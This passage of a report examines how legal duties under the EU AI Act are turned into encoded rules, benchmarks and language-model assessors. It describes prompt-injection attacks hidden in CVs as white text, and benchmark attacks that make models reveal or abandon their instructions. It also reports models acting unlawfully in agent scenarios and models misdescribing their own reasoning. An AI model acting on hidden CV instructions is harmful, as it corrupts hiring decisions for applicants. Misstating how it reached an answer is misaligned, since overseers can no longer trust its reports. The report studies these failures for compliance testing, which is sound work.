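The Dutch government already runs official encodings, which makes a rarer kind of test possible. Its environment and planning portal uses published decision tables to determine, for instance, whether someone needs a permit or must notify the authorities. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 write versions of 95 of these decision models from the legal text. For 58 of them, he could run the official and generated versions on the same inputs, 13,080 combinations in all.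 On average, the two versions gave the same result 51% to 53% of the time.

That figure is harsh in some respects. It gives strange combinations the same weight as common ones, and many of the tested permit models contained a placeholder input that is always false. It also averages very uneven results. Graus ran each model five times, with a different example in the prompt each time. With the fullest prompt and counting only the best run, 19 of the 58 matched the official version completely and 29 matched it on at least 90% of inputs. However, a company without an official version could not tell which run was best.

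Structural resemblance to the official model was again a poor guide to whether the generated version would give the same answers. For a rule on wind turbine noise, the generated version had nearly the same structure as the official one but gave the same answer only 30% of the time. For a rule on alarm systems, it had two decision steps instead of nine but gave the same answer every time. It had left out steps that only passed a value along.

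Giving the model a fixed list of inputs and possible outputs made its encodings 37% to 54% more similar in structure to the official ones. People in the Australian experiment also did better after a meeting to settle the terms. Long sentences made the results worse, as did frequent cross-references in the models that decide on permits, and the AI Act has plenty of both. A sensible division of labour is for a lawyer to define the facts and possible results, a language model to draft the logic, and the lawyer to review the edge cases.

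### Records of real decisions

Both comparisons so far set one reading of the law against another. Records of how the law has actually worked would be a better check, but they are scarce. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) draws on a good set from South Korea, where listed companies state in each annual report whether they are a small or medium-sized enterprise. That status brings tax, procurement and financing benefits. Bae's test collection, LexTemporis, pairs 10,901 of these statements, each for one company in one year, with every version of the rules that governed them.

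In 2015, revenue replaced headcount and capital as the test of company size. A transitional provision in the addenda to the amending decree let companies that were small under the old test keep that status until the end of March 2018. Bae wrote a program for the rules and compared its answers with the companies' statements for 2015 to 2017. The two agreed in 83% to 86% of cases, depending on the year, when the program left out the transitional provision, and in 89% to 90% when it included the provision.

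Using revenue limits from the wrong year did less damage than leaving out that provision. When Bae applied the 2025 limits to the years 2015 to 2023, only 3.5% of the size decisions changed. An encoder's effort is probably better spent on the transitional articles than on updating every threshold.

Some of the remaining disagreements do not count against the program. In a sample of 60, about a third involved a requirement that Bae had deliberately left out, that the company be independent of a larger group. Another quarter or so involved events before the data begin. However, two thirds of the statements are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would score 66%, which makes the overall agreement of 89% less impressive. Agreement was 77% among companies within 20% of the revenue limit, where the law is hardest to apply.

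The records were most useful on a point where the text is unclear. The transitional provision could mean that a company that lost its protected status in 2018 got the ordinary three-year grace period, or that it got none. Bae's program used the second reading. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the statements, and 130 of those fit Bae's reading. The other 59 mostly came from companies that had copied the previous year's sentence word for word, which looks more like habit than a view of the law.

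Bae does not treat this as proof. The companies assess themselves, and a court could find all of them wrong. Errors in the data can also decide which reading it supports when the question is close. The split between the two readings was nearly even until an audit corrected about 2% of the labels. Real decisions can be unlawful on a large scale, too. A program that reproduced every robodebt notice would have matched the record perfectly, including the unlawful notices.

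If an encoder adjusts the rules until they fit the records, the fit is no longer strong evidence that the rules are right. Bae chose the start of the grace period this way, then checked the choice by splitting the companies at random into two halves 1,000 times. Each time, he chose the start date on one half and tested it on the other. The same date came out best in every split.

Bae also had language models write the program, and the results depended heavily on what they were compared with. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, measured against Bae's own program and against the companies' statements.

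| Legal text given to the model | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with the companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Provisions selected by Bae's search system | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Fixed list of three main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The search system looks close to solving the problem only in the middle column. Measured against what the companies did, its lead over the fixed list shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.6. This is partly because Bae's program itself agrees with the companies only 89% of the time, so a perfect copy of it can't do better. But the model also reproduced Bae's reading where the companies had done something else. In the comparison Bae planned in advance, no way of supplying the law was better across all four models he tested.

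Most published tests of legal programs resemble the middle column because they check the program against answers written by someone who read the same law. The Dutch figures are a milder case, since the official tables are also a reading of the law, but one that the government uses every day. A company without outside records should at least describe its score as agreement with its own lawyer.

The model must also have no access to the answers. Bae discarded a first round of results after the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, the model given no legal text produced the correct revenue limit every time. When run in an isolated folder, it did so 60% of the time.

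The AI Act has no such records yet, because its high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Providers' register entries for exempt Annex III systems may eventually supply some. Like the Korean reports, those entries will be self-assessments by companies with an interest in the answer. The most convincing Korean statements were those that made the company lose a benefit. Nearly every exemption claimed on the AI Act register will save the provider money, so these entries will deserve less trust. Data protection authorities' decisions are already available for parts of the GDPR, but they mostly concern cases that somebody complained about.

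### Versions and validity dates

An encoding that passes all of these checks can still become wrong when the law changes. The Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act's timetable, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) calls "a moving target", and made every program that contained the original dates wrong. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), negotiators agreed on the amendment on 7 May 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June, but it took effect only on 27 July.

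Suppose the company with the sorting software planned to put a new product for recruiters on the market on 1 September 2026. To find out whether Articles 9 to 15 would apply on that day, it ran its compliance program on 1 July and again on 1 August.

| | Run on 1 July 2026 | Run on 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text in force on the day of the run | Article 113 as enacted | Article 113 as amended |
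| Start of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Answer for a product first sold on 1 September 2026 | The duties apply | The duties do not apply yet |

The software, the sale date and the high-risk classification are the same in both columns, and each answer was correct when the program gave it. A program that still had the old date in September would have reported a breach that did not exist. If the programmer had overwritten the old date, the new answer would be right, but nobody could explain the July report, and an auditor might take it for a bug.

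Systems already on the market when the duties start stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so "not yet" is also an incomplete answer. The product sold in September 2026 may never come under Articles 9 to 15, while an identical one first sold in January 2028 will. Besides today's date, the program needs the date of first sale and a record of design changes. This exemption is the same kind of provision that changed the result in Korea, and it is just as easy to miss for someone who encodes only the main articles.

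Each encoded rule should therefore have its own version with validity dates. The minimum is probably this:

- the exact text it encodes, and the dates between which that text was in force;
- the date from which the duty applies, which may be years later;
- any transitional provision, as a separate rule with its own start and end;
- the date on which someone encoded the rule, and who reviewed it.

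When the law changes, the encoder closes the old version and adds a new one. Every check then records both the date it applies to and the date it was run. The program can also store an amendment that legislators have agreed but not yet published, marked as not in force. On 1 July, the company would have seen from such an entry that the answer was about to change.

The latest text published before a given date does not always give the law that applies on that date. In the United States, the tax authority publishes many of the amounts for a tax year in the autumn before it, so a program that picks the newest document in November gets next year's figures. Bae found that using the wrong year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the 2,000 returns in his American test set. Korea has the reverse problem, because its official consolidated text keeps transitional provisions at the end long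 after they have expired.

The solver is also useful after an amendment. Vernie and Grabmair suggest comparing a statute before and after a change, so that the edge cases are situations where the legal outcome has changed. For the high-risk test, these should include some radio equipment. If the solver also lists a recruitment tool, the encoder has made a mistake, because the Omnibus did not change that part of the test.

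Once a lawyer has decided an edge case, it is worth adding to a permanent test set, along with the lawyer's answer and the version of the law that the answer rests on. The company can rerun the set whenever it edits the code. After the law is amended, a few answers ought to change, and a person should confirm each change before the new version of the code goes into use.

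## Turning measurable requirements into tests, and using language models as assessors

A program can check whether the instructions for the sorting software contain an accuracy figure, but someone has to run the software to find out whether it is robust. The result is evidence of whether a legal duty has been met only if the test measures what the duty requires. For other duties, the evidence is in documents, which companies have started giving to language models to judge.

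### From a legal duty to a pass mark

Suppose the company rebuilds its sorting software on a large language model. Article 15 requires the software to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and to withstand outsiders who try to manipulate it. To test either requirement, the company has to make a series of choices and justify each one.

| | Robustness | Cybersecurity | What needs justifying |
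|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Resilience to attempts to alter use, output or performance | The provision applies to this system, in its current wording |
| Technical property | A spelling mistake in a CV does not change its rank | A hidden instruction in a CV does not change its rank | The property is part of what the law requires |
| Benchmark | Pairs of CVs that differ only in spelling | CVs with commands in white text on a white page | The cases resemble real applications and real attacks |
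| Score | Share of pairs with the same rank | Share of attacks that fail | Someone else could repeat the measurement |
| Threshold | 95% | 100% | The level is good enough for deciding who gets an interview |

The technical property is always narrower than the law. Article 15 also mentions backup plans and, for systems that keep learning, the danger that biased outputs become new training data. Software whose output is unaffected by spelling mistakes could still fail on both.

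The score needs a margin of error. If the rank stays the same in 144 of 150 pairs, the result is 96%, which looks like a pass. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 98% (a 95% confidence interval), and the company would need roughly 2,000 pairs to tell 96% from 95%. A program can allow for this:

- met: the whole interval is at or above the threshold;
- not met: the whole interval is below it;
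- unknown: the threshold is inside the interval.

A system that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If none of 150 hidden commands works, the true success rate is probably below 2%, because three divided by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit. That calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but applicants' attacks won't, since anyone who finds a command that works can post it online for others to copy.

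The threshold is the hardest choice to defend. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand, so a provider that sets a 95% threshold after seeing its system score 96% has not complied. The requirement to be "as resilient as possible" also compares the system with what the provider could have achieved. If an easy change would have raised the score to 99%, passing at 95% is a weak answer to an authority that asks why the provider didn't make that change.

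### COMPL-AI, the first attempt for the whole Act

In October 2024, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt to link the AI Act as a whole to benchmarks. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, they collected the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, turned them into 18 technical requirements and looked for published tests of language models to match them.

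They chose five benchmarks to test robustness. One takes MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and rewrites the questions with spelling errors, dialect or paraphrases to see whether the model's score drops. Two others make small edits to a text that change the right answer, to see whether the model notices. The last two check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. They tested cybersecurity with two sets of handwritten attacks designed to make a model abandon or reveal its instructions, or break rules it has been given.

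Twelve requirements had at least one benchmark. Of the other six, corrigibility and explainability had no usable test, and forms or summaries of other results covered the remaining four. INSAIT, one of the institutions behind the project, counts 27 benchmarks. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (Ivanov and Penchev, 2024) also lists 27 entries, but one is the form on energy use. Guldimann and colleagues could run at most 23 benchmarks on the 12 models they tested, partly because the developers had not released their training data.

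Some of the 18 requirements have a weak basis in the law. Corrigibility comes from Article 7, which lists what the Commission must consider before adding uses to the high-risk list, including how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. The article does not make this a duty of providers. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, but the benchmark measures whether a model recites passages from books, which doesn't show whether a provider has such a policy. Article 14 is entirely about human oversight, yet it produced no technical requirement because Guldimann and colleagues tested models in isolation, and oversight depends on the system and people around the model.

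Every benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, and the suite averages them. The table shows four of the 12 models.

| Model | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness | Well-being | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
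| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Mistral-7B's score for robustness and safety is less than half of GPT-4 Turbo's, but its overall score is only 0.12 lower. Guldimann and colleagues justify the equal weights in the overall score by noting that the Act does not rank its requirements. But each requirement applies separately, so a provider can't make up for poor cybersecurity by doing well on another requirement. A legal check should therefore report each score and leave out the average.

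The privacy column is misleading for another reason. Every model scored perfectly for protecting personal data because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them, so these scores are not evidence of compliance. All 12 models scored 0 for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark, but the duty to mark AI-generated content did not apply in 2024, and a provider can add the mark outside the model.

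The test for disclosure has a similar problem. It gives a model 74 scenarios in which the model should deny being human. But Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and a clear notice above the chat window may meet that requirement whatever the model answers.

COMPL-AI can't return "met" or "not met" because the Act contains no number to compare 0.83 with, and Guldimann and colleagues state that nobody should read their results as legally binding. Testing a model also differs from testing the software that uses it. The sorting software's provider could report that the underlying model still passes an exam with misspelt questions, but that would be very weak evidence of whether a misspelt CV drops forty places.

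### A second version, and a bank's dashboard

Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because models improve until nearly all of them get top marks, or because the questions leak into training data and a high score shows only that a model has memorized the answers. According to the project page for ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*, the developers were replacing many of the tests for these reasons by March 2026. The perturbed exam now uses a harder edition of MMLU, and new tasks include graduate-level science questions and real programming problems. The page warns against comparing scores from the two versions, even for a benchmark with the same name, because the tests are run differently. In some multiple-choice tests, the suite now scores the model's written answer instead of the probabilities it assigns to each option. A threshold set for the first version is therefore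 not valid for the second.

The new list has benchmarks for nine requirements, but no longer has any for personal data, copyright, training data or watermarks. Dropping the uninformative privacy test is an improvement, although it leaves the company with no privacy test to run. The list's cyberattack tests cover the same two kinds of weakness as in 2024.

The French bank BNP Paribas has built a dashboard based on COMPL-AI's requirements so that staff who approve AI projects can read the results without programming. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models against five of the requirements.

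| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robustness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cyber resilience | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Privacy | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Capabilities | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| Toxicity | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Overall gauge (of 100) | 66.4 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 67.0 |

The first row could mislead someone preparing evidence for Article 15. The proper robustness test could not run because the bank's setup did not expose the probabilities it needs, and a simpler substitute gave every model full marks. The privacy scores are identical because the program scanned a set of 230 invented banking documents and did not test the models. Quériaux and colleagues explain both results. The dashboard marks the substitute test in its detailed view, but the gauge does not show it, even though robustness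 makes up a fifth of the total. Without the robustness row, Mistral 7B's total would fall from 67.0 to about 58.7.

The dashboard divides scores into bands at 0.40 and 0.70. Quériaux and colleagues call these thresholds policy choices that do not come from the Act. Three of the four models score below 0.40 for cyber resilience, yet all four get an orange rating overall. The scores themselves also depend on thresholds. A capability score of 0.800 means that the model passed an internal threshold on four of five benchmarks, not that it answered 80% of questions correctly.

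Ten employees answered 42 of 60 factual questions correctly with the dashboard, compared with 27 of 60 with the raw files, which they always used first. With the dashboard, nine of the ten correctly counted how many results fell into each band, up from one with the raw files. But only three correctly counted how many benchmarks a result rested on, down from seven, because the dashboard groups benchmarks under each requirement. Reviewers need the benchmark count to judge whether to trust a score. Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, so it is not yet known how compliance staff would do.

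Every export identifies the run that produced it, and the weights and limits are in versioned files. In an investigation, the company could therefore show that it fixed a threshold before the test, as Article 9 requires, and that the figures belong to the version it sold. An authority would still want to know whether the test cases resembled the real use, whether the developer could have trained on them, and what happened to runs with worse results. To answer the last question, the company has to keep every run.

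Suitable tests may not exist for the most powerful general-purpose models. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) argues that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks that the new rules focus on.

### Official tools that run tests

Singapore's government was early to offer test software as well as questions. Its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched AI Verify in 2022 and released the code in 2023. The company answers questions about its processes and points to documents for each of AI Verify's eleven principles. For fairness, explainability and robustness, AI Verify also runs technical tests on the company's own computers. These tests suit conventional models that classify or predict from tables and images, which would include an older version of the sorting software. AI Verify sets no ethical standard of its own and does not certify that a system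 is safe, so the company still has to choose and defend its limits.

AI Verify's original tests do not cover language models. In 2024, Singapore released Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks on language models and supports red-teaming, where people or programs try to make a model produce unwanted output. In 2025, Singapore followed with a draft starter kit for testing finished applications against four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, leaked data and manipulative prompts. Testing the application is closer to what Article 15 requires, because the Act regulates the whole recruitment system, not just the model inside it.

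The French project PANAME addresses the problem that COMPL-AI's privacy test could not solve. The data protection authority CNIL, the national cybersecurity agency, a government centre for digital expertise and a research project on privacy announced it in June 2025. They planned to spend 18 months developing a software library, at least partly open source, for testing whether someone can extract personal data from a model. Under a December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting such data is insignificant. For the company with the sorting software, the test result could therefore determine whether the GDPR applies to the model itself. "Insignificant" has no numerical threshold, so a person would still have to make that decision, even with a very good extraction test.

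Data protection authorities already have tools of this kind for websites. In January 2024 the Board released a free auditing program that both its authorities and website owners can use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had earlier published its Website Evidence Collector. These programs visit a site and record, for example, which cookies it sets before the visitor clicks anything. The auditor then decides which of those cookies were strictly necessary and so needed no consent, which is a sensible division of work. Companies can also run the same program before the authority does, which no provider can yet do for robustness under Article 15.

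### Language models that grade compliance files

Much of the evidence for Articles 9 to 15 is text, such as risk assessments, test reports and descriptions of how people oversee the system. A language model can read hundreds of pages in minutes, so companies would like to use one to judge whether these documents show compliance.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models agree with legal experts on this task. Providers keep their real files confidential, so GPT-4.1-mini invented high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring. For each system, it wrote instructions on whether and how to breach one of five articles (9, 10, 12, 14 or 15), then an extract of technical documentation that followed those instructions. About a third of the 120 extracts were meant to be compliant.

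Six people with legal training labelled the extracts. Three of them read each extract and rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also found the extracts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5. Their agreement on compliance was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. Two of the six had strong and opposite leanings, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. One credit-scoring file got a 1 from one expert and a 5 from the other two. Article 15 was one of the two articles that divided them most.

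Ten models then rated the same extracts. The table compares five of them with the experts' median. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A positive bias means the model rated the extracts more generously than the experts did.

| Model (all from 2025 or earlier) | Kappa | Average error in points | Bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
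| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the experts' on 113 of the 120 extracts. The weakest model, o3 mini, rated more than half of the extracts higher than the experts did and only two lower. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its tendency to rate too high but made its ratings less accurate on every other measure.

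The figures 0.863 and 0.651 are different statistics, and a median of three opinions is steadier than any one of them, so comparing the two doesn't show that the model beats the lawyers. The faults in the files may also be easier to find than real ones, since a language model planted them on instruction. The assessment is also based only on what the file contains, so if the sorting company falsely writes that it tested 2,000 pairs of CVs, even a perfect reader would give it a 5.

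### Labels that a model wrote

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, March 2026) tests the earlier question of which risk class a system belongs to. For its data set, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each for a class chosen in advance. Mistral Small 3.2, which could look up articles of the Act, then classified the descriptions. Precision is the share of a model's assignments to a class that are correct, recall is the share of that class it finds, and F1 combines the two.

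| Class | Descriptions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model put about ten of the 86 high-risk systems in another class (a recall of 0.88), so the results in the two upper rows are less reassuring than they look. If a company used the model to decide which systems need no legal review, some of those ten could go on sale without anyone having checked them against Articles 9 to 15.

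The labels are a bigger problem than the scores. A description is labelled high-risk because it was generated from a prompt for a high-risk system, and no lawyer checked whether it described one. Davvetas and colleagues themselves mention a system, labelled high-risk, that manipulates social media to influence voters and might be prohibited. They also define the limited-risk class partly by Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. Part of the confusion in the lower rows may therefore come from the benchmark itself. One of their formulas makes a system eligible for the market only if it belongs to a high-risk category and meets every obligation, which taken literally would ban spam filters. They describe the experiment as a showcase and call for validation by legal experts.

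A model can also learn another model's opinions. In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to write 1,684 scenarios from the AI Act and 1,012 from the GDPR, half of them labelled "permitted" and half "prohibited". They trained a small model on half of the scenarios, with DeepSeek's reasoning as the example, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on average. Some of that gain may be legal skill, but some is probably better imitation of DeepSeek. Three doctoral students rated a sample of the scenarios highly, which makes gross errors less likely. The two labels don't cover high-risk systems that are lawful only if the provider meets a long list of obligations.

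### Exceptions and unstated facts

Many exceptions in the AI Act have exceptions of their own. For example, the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply if the system profiles people. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with this structure. One set of rules imitates a construction insurance policy. The policy does not pay for damage done to reach a defective part unless the project is worth at least £100 million. That exception does not apply if the defect was in the design, unless the project is worth at least £500 million.

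In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right on another set, based on an invented law about certifying spacecraft crews. Simpson and colleagues then reran each of the seven failed cases ten times and got no correct answers, so asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer would not have helped. A more detailed prompt reduced the number of eligible people the model rejected from seven to four, but also made it accept 20 ineligible people.

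A month later the same tests gave different results, although the models had kept their names.

| Model and test | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74, with 16 cases added |

Two models improved and one got slightly worse. A company that had validated Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March would have had no notice that its figure was out of date. GPT-5.3 was no longer available by April, so nobody could repeat its results.

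Some models still made mistakes on a set of 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to reason briefly before answering, and 19 on its default setting, where it answered at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. All three imperfect runs failed on the same case, granting cover that the policy refused. Newer models may well solve all 20, but this kind of error is dangerous in a compliance check because the model applied an exception that was not available.

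Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which makes the rule engine they compare with the models. The engine's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the correct answers come from the same written rules that the engine runs. Another limitation is that a non-lawyer wrote the insurance cases. The team's figures on silent changes do not depend on the engine.

Models also fill gaps in a text with assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, June 2026) gave five models clauses from real confidentiality agreements, each with a statement that might or might not follow from it. One clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". It doesn't follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state any. When the researchers relabelled an existing data set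 by this strict test, they found that 71 statements accepted by earlier annotators did not follow from their clauses.

The models' main mistake was to accept such statements. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 20.3% of all cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 30.4%. Wang and colleagues then had each model translate the clause and the statement into logic and passed the result to Z3, a constraint solver. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this error fell to 3.9% and overall accuracy rose from 63.1% to 74.5%. For the other four models, this method was less accurate than the plain prompt, mostly because the translations left out something needed for the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate still, at 83.0%, when it read the logic itself instead of using the solver. But the models often gave answers that contradicted the solver's while writing as if they had worked through the formulas.

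A model could make the same mistake with a compliance file. Suppose the sorting company's file contains the sentence "We tested the system against manipulated CVs." A model might conclude that the system withstands manipulated CVs, but the sentence doesn't give the test's result, so the right answer is "unknown". Even trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the contract cases, so the instructions need to define how much the assessor may assume.

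### Answers to questions about the Act

Companies also ask assistants legal questions directly. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), a study by the consultancy regenold, compared five specialist assistants with three general ones on 110 questions written or revised by experts. With access to the web or to the Act, GPT-5.5 answered between 85% and 89% of the questions completely correctly. Only two specialist assistants scored higher overall, mainly because their answers were shorter and their references more precise. They were correct about as often as GPT-5.5.

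Answers most often lost marks on whether a system that removes duplicates for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The answer key required a clear "no". The grader, GPT-5.4, judged each of the 16 answers three times and failed them in 45 of the 48 judgements, usually because the answer was "not necessarily". That is arguably the better answer, because such a system is high-risk if it profiles people. A human reviewer checked a sample of 50 judgements and agreed with the grader on all of them, which shows that the grader applied the key faithfully but not that the key was right. The key also reflects the law on 1 May 2026. One question is about systems on the market before 2 August 2026, a date that the Digital Omnibus has since replaced for high-risk systems.

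Even a model that can explain the law correctly may not follow it. IT Brief UK reports on a test called LARA, which puts models into ten scenarios based on the GDPR and the AI Act and records what they do. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted lawfully in about 54% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 38%. A company that lets an agent collect evidence for a compliance check therefore has to limit which personal data the agent can open.

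### When a model may screen and when a person decides

A language model is useful where its mistakes waste only some reading time. It can find the passage about human oversight in a 300-page file, list required topics that seem to be missing, or pick which of forty supplier files a lawyer should open first. If about one in five of its high-risk flags is wrong, as in the test by Davvetas and colleagues, the lawyer spends an extra afternoon reading.

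A person has to decide in these cases:

- The answer would remove a duty, for example because the model thinks an exemption applies.
- The requirement is a standard, such as an "appropriate" level of robustness.
- The model can't quote a passage that supports its conclusion.
- Two models, or a model and the encoded rules, disagree.

Where the encoded rules cover a question, the program should run them and use the language model only to propose the inputs. For Article 6, the model could suggest that the software profiles people and quote the sentence in the manual that shows it. Once a person has confirmed that input, the rules give the same result every time, even if the model changes.

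Before using an assessor, the company should test it on its own files, including some with deliberate faults, such as a test report without results, and compare its answers with a lawyer's. The company should record the model's name, its settings, the prompt and the date, and repeat the test on a schedule, since the model can change while its name stays the same. It is also worth including the faulty files in the reviewers' normal work, because a reviewer who approves a test report without results is probably accepting the model's answers without reading the files.

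## What is lost when a legal standard becomes a rule

When the company with the sorting software decides that a spelling mistake may change an applicant's rank in at most 5% of cases, it turns a standard ("as resilient as possible") into a rule. The EU's legislators could have put that number into Article 15 themselves. Lawmakers often have good reasons to leave words open, even though the missing number looks like an oversight to a programmer.

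### Why laws use open words

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule covers a family car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, and traced it to two limits on the people who write rules. They can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. The park's managers wanted quiet but never weighed it against a child's fun, so someone has to make that choice when the first toy car arrives.

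A drafter could try to settle in advance what a ban on vehicles covers by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. That definition bans the toy car, but also electric wheelchairs. Hart objected that such definitions decide cases before anyone knows what is at stake in them. He also thought people need rules they can apply without asking an official. In his view, every legal system compromises between that need and the need to leave some questions open until a case arises.

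The American legal economist Louis Kaplow asked when it is cheaper to fix a norm's content in advance than to judge each case afterwards. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), he argues that a rule costs more to write, because someone has to research what it should contain. A standard costs more to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict what a court will decide. The number of similar cases therefore matters most. In simplified form:

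a rule is cheaper if the cost of working out its content < number of cases × saving per case

If a study to set an accuracy limit for recruitment software cost €300,000, and the limit saved €2,000 in legal advice and argument per product, the rule would pay for itself after 150 products. For a type of system that only three companies sell, judging each system individually would be cheaper.

Kaplow also warns against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard, because a rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. The accuracy limit could vary with the kind of job, the number of applicants and the harm from a mistake. But each refinement needs its own research and covers fewer products, while a limit that fits a case badly has drawbacks too.

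### What a number leaves out

The company might decide that 90% agreement with experienced recruiters is an "appropriate" level of accuracy. On 1,000 old applications, its software disagrees with the recruiters 100 times and just passes. If those 100 include all 60 applicants with foreign degrees, the software is useless for that group. Someone judging whether the accuracy is "appropriate" can take this into account, but the rule considers only the total number of errors.

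Proportionality is even harder to put into a number, because it means weighing a harm against the purpose of the action that causes it. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the AI Act's risk classes as the result of such weighing. For example, the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions unless it is used for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion may be the same. A risk score can account for the purpose only if someone assigns it a value.

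Even the probability of harm depends on what one counts. If the sorting software makes a harmful mistake in one of every 10,000 CVs, the risk per CV is 0.01%. If it reads 50,000 CVs a year, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is over 99%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low risk class will prefer the first. Gasiola and colleagues still recommend estimating the probability, but under several interpretations, and after assessing how severe the harm would be.

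A rule also has no exceptions for situations that nobody foresaw. An employer might have its system reject every application that arrives after midnight on the closing date, and then its website might fail for the last six hours. A recruiter would readily extend the deadline. A programmer can add an exception for outages afterwards, but too late to help the applicants who missed the deadline because of this one.

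People can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. An employer could require its reviewers to override at least 2% of the software's rankings, to prove that they really oversee it. Towards the end of the month, a reviewer who has agreed with every ranking will override a few at random to meet the quota, which makes the decisions worse while the log appears to show better oversight.

Finally, people lose the chance to contest what a norm means. A rejected applicant can argue in court that 90% is not "appropriate" for software that screens most of the jobs in a town, and a judge who agrees changes what providers have to do. If the 90% is only a setting in the company's program, the applicant may never learn of it. Publishing the number helps, as long as courts can still reject it.

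### The four-fifths rule

American employment law offers a well-documented case of a number taking over from a standard. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group more than others, even if the employer meant no harm. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for spotting such practices:

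ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies will "generally" treat a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The table applies this threshold to three imaginary employers. The test statistic is the difference between the two selection rates divided by the difference that chance would typically produce. If it is above about 2, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

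| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Test statistic |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 50 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 0.82 | Pass | 1.3 |
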